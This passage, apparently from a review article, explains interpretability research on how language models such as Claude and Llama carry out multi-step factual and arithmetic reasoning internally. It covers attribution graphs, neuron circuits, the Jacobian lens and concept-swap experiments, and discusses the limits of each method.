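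For any single prompt, the researchers can make the copy exact. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, so every head moves information between the same positions in the same proportions as in the original run. Finally, they freeze the factors by which the model rescales its activations. The copy then reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two networks compute the answer in the same way.

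Freezing these quantities leaves each feature's threshold as the only nonlinear step. The direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a product:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the connecting weight. This weight adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, including routes through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its activation before the threshold. The complete set of edges for one prompt is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens.

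Suppose that a feature promoting the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4.5 and receives these edges. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Activation | Connecting weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |

The total is 6.4, so the feature is active. The feature would turn off without the edge from Texas, which supplies less than half of the input, because the total would fall to 3.4. It would also turn off without the edge from "say a capital", which would leave a total of 4.4. Without the direct edge from Dallas, the total would be 5.4 and the feature would stay on. An edge's size doesn't reliably predict what would happen if the edge were missing, so researchers have to test this separately.

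Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues first convert each edge into its share of the target's total input, ignoring signs. They then multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the combined influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, Texas has a share of 3/6.4, or 47%, in the "Austin" feature. If that feature has a share of one half in the final logit, the path from Texas through it has a strength of about 0.23. Nodes with little influence on the output drop out. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and only 20% of the explained behaviour.

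The last step is manual. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers read texts that activate each feature, label it and group features that play the same role on the prompt. On a prompt about an acronym, three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts played the same role, because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. The researchers also tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. Some of the manual groups are loose, such as the one for the basketball player Michael Jordan, which includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

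### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin".

The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" group, bypassing Texas, so Haiku's graph contains both the two-step chain and the shortcut.

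These graphs normally show several routes to the same answer. When Haiku names the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one route leads from his name to basketball, while another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general. In the addition problem 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the sum and another determines its last digit, and 95 satisfies both. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

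The two-step route to "Austin" combines partial answers in a similar way. The Texas features alone could lead to many words connected with Texas, and the "say a capital" features could lead to any capital, but "Austin" fits both.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They set the features in one group to a negative multiple of their usual activation, a stronger intervention than ablation, and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output.

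Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" directly, Haiku's completion was no longer a capital. These results support the view that finding the state and detecting the request for a capital are separate steps.

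They don't reveal how much Haiku relies on the two-step route, because suppressing Dallas weakens the direct association too.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment also comes from the method itself. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, then let the model run normally except for its attention patterns, which stay frozen. Any changes in features before that layer match the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But according to the companion paper, the team typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

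### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento".

This is the strongest of the three grades of evidence in the first section. A stored link from Oakland to Sacramento could explain the answer only if the features labelled "California" also encoded the city's name. That is less likely because the labels are based on texts from many sources, but a source prompt without a city, like the earlier postal code example, would have ruled it out more directly.

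Lindsey and colleagues also changed the answer with other replacements. Some worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly, and in those cases the new concept was not a US state. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit that the Dallas prompt activated. The second step may therefore be partly specific to states, rather than a lookup that works equally well for any place with a capital.

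During the swap, the direct route from Dallas presumably still favoured "Austin", but the California features outweighed it. The experimenters choose how strongly to inject those features, and a strong enough injection could outweigh almost any direct route. The swap therefore doesn't measure how much Haiku normally relies on each route. The evidence also comes from a few prompts, although Anthropic's researchers later ran larger-scale swaps in the Claude 4.5 models, as the next section explains.

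### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the Dallas example, the model computes the intermediate result and uses it within one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues also found intermediate results that the model computes several words before it needs them.

The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Attention heads can read from this position in all later passes, so the candidates remain available while the model writes the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, by combining the required sound with the meaning of the line.

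When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the earlier words of the line, so that "rabbit" could plausibly finish the sentence.

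Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Where circuit tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". The Dallas graph is good evidence that Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps, but it doesn't show how often.

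Frozen attention causes many of the failures. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier position. On a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but leaves out the matching step that makes an induction head work. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in much smaller models. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the position after the letter B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The Dallas graph has the same gap, since it does not show why attention heads bring the right information to the end of the prompt.

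Anthropic's researchers have since worked on this problem. In a July 2025 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs.

Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what in the prompt had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers may need to know why those features did not fire.

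A more basic concern is that the transcoder may reach the right output by a different computation from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change to both models and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences then grew substantially from layer to layer. These differences matter for multi-hop questions because a claim about two consecutive steps depends on effects many layers apart. The Sacramento swap is therefore stronger evidence than the graph, because the researchers observed its result in Haiku's own output.

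### Why a circuit for all prompts is harder to find

Attention patterns and error nodes change with every prompt, so an attribution graph describes only the prompt it comes from. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the Oakland question separately to learn that it uses a similar circuit.

Comparing graphs across prompts is difficult because features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features may therefore play the same role on different prompts, and a researcher who counts shared features will underestimate how often a mechanism recurs. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by splitting concepts more finely.

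Ideally, researchers could read the circuit from the weights, as Olah and colleagues tried to do with InceptionV1. A transcoder does have weights that stay the same for every prompt. The direct connection from a source feature s to a target feature t through the residual stream is

V(s→t) = ⟨Σ W_dec(s→ℓ), W_enc(t)⟩

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far what s writes overlaps with what t reads. This quantity is known as a virtual weight.

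Every pair of features has a virtual weight, including pairs that never fire in the same text. Since features have overlapping directions in the residual stream, many unrelated ones are connected. These connections, called interference weights, are useless or harmful to the model. They can be large, and their values alone don't distinguish them from useful weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was their team's main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

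*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measured these weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. Writing these parameters out as separate connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million virtual weights.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. The model still predicts "E" because that token has the highest total score. The direct path from the current token, the attention heads and the MLP layer each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three score "E" fairly high.

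The study measured a virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises when the weight is missing. The weight's size does not determine either property. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of information), and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.1 nats.

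The description was still long after pruning. Even by a strict standard, the model had more helpful virtual weights than parameters. The study suggests that a better set of features might reduce the number.

Looking at weights individually can also be misleading, because their effects can cancel. One feature fired strongly only on line breaks, yet its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. Position affected the feature by two routes whose effects added up to a nearly constant value, so a token's position made little difference to the feature's activation.

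One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. This removes many irrelevant pairs, but it also discards cases where one feature reliably stops another from firing, since the two are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues had more success by restricting the task. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. This method is harder to apply to state capitals because no short list covers all the ways of asking about them.

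### The same question in Llama

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat these experiments on Haiku, because its weights are not public. They can use the open-source library circuit-tracer to compute attribution graphs for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data, lists both Google DeepMind's transcoders for its Gemma 3 models and a version of circuit tracing with interpretable attention from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

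*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, 2026) traces circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without using a transcoder. Its method also freezes attention and the other nonlinear steps, so it too cannot explain why heads attend where they do. But it avoids imitation error because the neurons belong to the original model.

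They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by examining the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on that task.

The method selected 257 neurons for the researchers' version of the Dallas question, which they put to the chat-tuned Llama. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the two Texas neurons made it name the capitals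 of other states.

The six groups match those in Haiku, although the model is different and the units are its own neurons. This makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. However, the researchers already knew Haiku's circuit and chose the 23 neurons by hand, which weakens this evidence. Some of the labels also fit only roughly. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'".

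Arora and colleagues also wrote 50 questions about state capitals and selected the "say a capital" neuron with the highest score on them. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model would be expected to answer "Texas" if it had found the state but failed to take the second step. That answer would be harder to explain if the model relied only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin. However, the test changes only a single neuron for the second step and does not swap one state for another.

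### What neurons contribute to a fact

Neuron circuits are practical only if people can understand the neurons and don't have to follow too many. In their companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these blocks on each pass increased the model's loss by 2.9%. A circuit could therefore leave out most neurons on any given token with little effect on the loss.

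They also found that most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, most of which had nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Some neurons still had several distinct functions, such as one that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

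Shone and Dunlap studied factual recall, including in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that Arora and colleagues had studied. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. So a link such as the one from Texas to Austin probably doesn't depend on a single neuron, even if each neuron involved is interpretable. This is compatible with the finding that changing one neuron changed most of the capital answers, because that neuron seems to promote capitals in general. Changing it may block the second step without altering any stored fact.

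Shone and Dunlap also show why researchers can misjudge a neuron if they only look at what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 looks polysemantic because it activates on prompts about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the name "John" in both answers. Its automatic description doesn't mention John. Arora and colleagues took their neuron descriptions from the same source, so some of the 234 neurons they left out of their Dallas diagram may have a clear role in the answer that isn't in their descriptions.

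## Unspoken intermediate concepts in the Claude 4.5 models

Lindsey and colleagues needed two hand-labelled graphs to swap Texas for California. Testing many questions requires a procedure that works the same way on all of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026. They assign every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, three models of increasing size. They then swap one concept for another along these directions and check whether the answer changes to match.

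### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores everything that the later layers would do to an activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates their average effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients. It records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another vector changes slightly. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, then

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

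where the average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where norm is the model's own rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, the formula gives the logit lens. Each row of W_U · J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector of one token. Pushing the residual stream along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token at the current position or a later one.

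The later positions matter because an intermediate concept is rarely the next word. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda gives the example of a model that has just read "Michael Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well appear soon. He notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position recover intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens does.

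Averaging over prompts is needed because the Jacobian for one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8" in a question about legs but not in most other texts, so the average mainly keeps the tendency to say "spider". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions with consistent effects across positions and contexts, and confirms this on open models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs produces most of the gradient, and proposes building the lens from only those pairs.

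On a prompt that requires identifying Mars and then its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.) The tuned lens, trained to match the final output, showed "red" from layer 38 onward. Across six sets of prompts, the J-lens recovered more known intermediate concepts than either alternative, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a small advantage for the J-lens in another model, Minerva-7B. In that model's later middle layers, the J-lens detected a withheld word on 25 prompts and the logit lens did so on 21.

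Below about layer 38, the J-lens shows little that people can interpret, and above about layer 92 it mostly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack interpretable concepts or the lens fails to detect them.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the J-lens at intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers take the J-lens vectors of "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V. They measure how much of each vector the activation h contains, exchange the two amounts and write the result back:

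c = V⁺ · h

h_new = h + V · (c_swapped − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It separates the amounts of the two concepts even if their vectors overlap. In an invented example, "spider" is the direction (1, 0), "ant" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation contains 5 units of the first and 1 of the second, which makes (5.6, 0.8). Projecting the activation onto each direction separately would give 5.6 and 4, because each projection includes some of the other concept. The pseudoinverse recovers 5 and 1. After the swap, the activation contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", which makes (4, 4). The swap doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors.

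The researchers make this swap at every token position over a range of layers. Sonnet's answer changes from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. At the normal setting, the activation determines the strength of the swap, so the researchers cannot keep raising the strength until the answer changes, as they could in the Dallas experiment.

The method also works on intermediate results that aren't facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" at the planning stage produced "the morning light", so the planned rhyme also determined the word before it. In another test, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" for happy and "switch" for sad. Exchanging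 them reversed the model's next choice in both cases. A stored association between words would not easily explain this result, which Nanda found particularly convincing.

### Fifty two-hop questions

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-hop factual prompts, drawing the replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened on 54% of prompts in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

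Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" might change the answer directly, without a second lookup, if the first partly overlaps with the vector for "8" and the second with the vector for "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each intervention worked. If the overlap were responsible, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier. The model therefore typically uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

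Nanda considers a related explanation, in which the model never performs two steps in sequence. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could separately work out "something French" and "a capital city" and add them to get Paris. Changing "France" would then change the answer, because "France" includes "something French". But if this explanation were right, changing "Paris" in the same layers should work about equally well, and in Claude it did not.

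### A small part of the activation

Any activation can be written as a combination of J-lens vectors, but most activations need many of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. At any given position, the part of the activation in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance. The rest of the representation might matter just as much for reasoning.

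To compare the two parts, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into the best-fitting combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which explained roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped concepts on 90 two-hop prompts.

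| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder had some effect, but mostly because later layers used it to reconstruct the concept inside the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, the effect nearly disappeared. An average over prompts also picks up properties unrelated to the concept, so the large variance of the remainder doesn't mean the model stores most of "China" there.

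### Three steps of arithmetic

Most of these questions have one intermediate step, but the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has two, 21 and 42. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 in a single pass. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The researchers also checked this order without the lens. They averaged activations over many sums in which the first result was 21, did the same for sums with a different first result, and added the difference between the averages to the residual stream at one layer. This changed Opus's answer only at around layer 71. The corresponding change to the second result worked at around layer 79, and the change to the final result worked only in the last few layers. Nanda points out that the researchers sampled only 25 layers, so the steps may overlap more than the results suggest.

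They then swapped individual parts of the calculation in Sonnet 4.5.

| Swap | Answer that should follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top prediction |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| "Doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| The final 7 to another number | Depends on the number | Became much likelier, but 49 stayed on top |
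| 4 or 17 to another number | Depends on the number | Almost none |

The first two rows are good evidence that the swapped vector did not contain a hidden answer. The researchers inserted the same number, 63, in both cases, and the model gave different answers depending on which step the number replaced. The third row shows that Sonnet had combined "times" and "2" into a single operation, doubling.

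The last row indicates that Sonnet performs the first addition outside the J-space. The researchers also drew an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, and most of the influence on the output came from parts of the activation that the vectors didn't describe. The J-lens can reveal several intermediate results, but not the attention heads and neurons that compute them.

In the middle layers, MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. About 1% of the attention heads there specialise in copying J-space content between positions. Ablating these heads removed a third of the J-lens's 25 highest-ranked words at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads, but changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. These results describe how the model moves intermediate concepts in general, but don't identify which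 components turn "spider" into "8".

### One concept, many questions

If the second step is a general lookup, a single representation of France should work for questions about its capital, its language and its continent. The researchers tested this with prompts that name the first concept outright. They wrote 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words, and made the same swap, such as France to China, whatever the question was. They tested 12 swaps for each kind of question, for a total of 192 trials.

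The right answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, in some for months, rarely for animals and never for number words. When it failed, the model usually kept its original answer, though the expected new one often rose in the ranking.

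A strong presence of the original concept's J-lens vector before the swap was a good predictor of success. Country names were most strongly present and number words least. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors of the number words. The arithmetic results fit this pattern, since swaps of computed values such as 21 worked but swaps of numbers in the prompt had a partial effect at best. The evidence that the model uses one representation to answer many questions is therefore strong for countries and weak for the rest.

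### Concepts that are present but not needed

The J-lens can also detect concepts that the task doesn't need. The researchers showed this with eight short passages that never named their language, though the model could recognise it. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Sonnet then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

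"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it.

In other cases, the information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Language models track the length of a line to break it at the right place. When Sonnet continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages.

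### Removing the strongest concepts

The researchers next removed J-space content without choosing a particular concept. At each position, over a range of layers, they ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent it from saying the answer. Sonnet normally gets nearly all of the two-hop questions right, but ablation over the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On ordinary text, the same kind of ablation changed far fewer predictions.

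In tests on 14 tasks, Sonnet still did well at judging sentiment and grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. Its scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers and multi-hop questions. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold intermediate results in its activations.

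Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But in the paper, TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model has to answer in its own words, was among the tasks on which performance fell below Haiku's level. The model may need the J-space to produce a fact but not to recognise it among several options. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

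### What a failed swap can mean

The swap failed on 30% of the two-hop prompts in Sonnet and Opus. The models may have used a shortcut on these prompts, but the swap may also have been too weak, or the J-lens vector may have been a poor match for the model's own representation of the concept. The failure rate therefore doesn't show how often the models used shortcuts. Nanda expects a poor match to do more harm in swaps than in reading, because an inaccurate vector removes only part of the old concept and adds noise along with the new one. A swap can also succeed when the model uses a shortcut, if the new concept outweighs it, as in the Dallas example.

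A known weakness of the J-lens is that it has vectors only for single tokens, so it reads "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens and the tuned lens have the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues tried a substitute, the template lens. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers average the model's activations at the point where the word would come next, then adjust for what all such passages have in common. Swapping the resulting directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed Claude's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not. J-lens swaps succeeded much less often as concepts grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths.

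The template lens has its own problems, such as a tendency to skip ahead to the answer, and it did poorly in an outside test. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared it with a new method, the Concept Lens, on pairs of fill-in-the-blank questions in five models. Depending on the model, the Concept Lens produced what the study counts as a clean swap in 15.7 to 59.4% of trials, and the template lens did so in 1.4 to 9.8%.

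Even a lens that covered every phrase would only produce a list. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

### Replications on open models

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, rebuilt the J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on identifying concepts across languages and in misspelled words. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, as one would expect if a country and its capital share most of their representation. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, since Qwen could only answer simple ones. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental errors or because the model is weaker than Claude. In some open models, the order of the steps does not hold, as the next section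 explains.

Despite these failures, Nanda accepts the central claim that models store intermediate variables in a form that many later computations can use. His team also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes such phrases as single tokens. Suppressing them made the model less likely to identify a pun such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". These preliminary findings suggest that the lens can sometimes reveal which operation a model is about to perform, as well as the intermediate results.

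*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kinds of task on additional open models. On multi-hop questions, the J-lens recovered the intermediate concept more reliably than the logit lens in all five models reported in detail. On arithmetic, however, the logit lens did better in four of the five, whereas in Claude the J-lens had been well ahead. Swaps along J-lens vectors shifted the models' predictions only modestly on two-hop questions, and hardly at all in the test of one concept with many questions. These scores are not comparable with the 54 to 70% in Claude, because *iLens* edited one layer at a time and averaged over all layers, including those where no swap would work. The paper's own method had larger effects. It calculates each edit from the gradient on the prompt itself, so it can use whatever changes the output on that prompt, while the J-lens has to use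 the same direction on every prompt.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested a model that takes images and text on questions that lead from a national flag to its country, then to the capital, and then to a fact about the capital. In 40 cases, replacing the country and the capital together changed the answer more often than replacing the country alone. The model may already have worked out the capital by the time the researchers replaced the country.

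## Factual questions of two to four steps in open models

In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. Researchers have looked for the same order of steps in open models since 2024, with mixed results.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured the two steps separately. They ran 45,595 prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations, on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

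To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they replaced "Superstition" with another song and compared the two probabilities. If the model had not identified the singer, the probability would be higher for the original prompt only about half the time. At the best layer, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest.

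For the second step, they calculated whether changing the activation slightly, in the direction that raises this probability fastest, would move the model's prediction towards the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%, and the best results were 64% in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. The largest model was better than the smallest at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

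Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two successes coincided about as often as they would if they were unrelated (0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45). The second test also records only the direction of the change, so a negligible effect counts as much as a decisive one. Success rates were much higher for some kinds of question. For questions about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, they were above 80% on both tests in all three models.

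### Turning an activation into text

The logit lens often misses concepts in early layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, therefore used Patchscopes, a method that has the model itself put an activation into words. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream at one position and one layer.
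2. Start a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Overwrite the residual stream at "x" with the saved vector at some layer, and let the model continue the text.

If the model then describes John Lennon, the saved vector contained information about him. Biran and colleagues tried every target layer, sampled three continuations for each, and counted the entity as present if any of them named it.

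They looked for the bridge entity at "Imagine", where the model has read the whole description of the performer, and for the answer at the last token, "is". The table shows the average layer at which each first appeared. The failures are questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failures | Answer, correct answers | Answer, failures |
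|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
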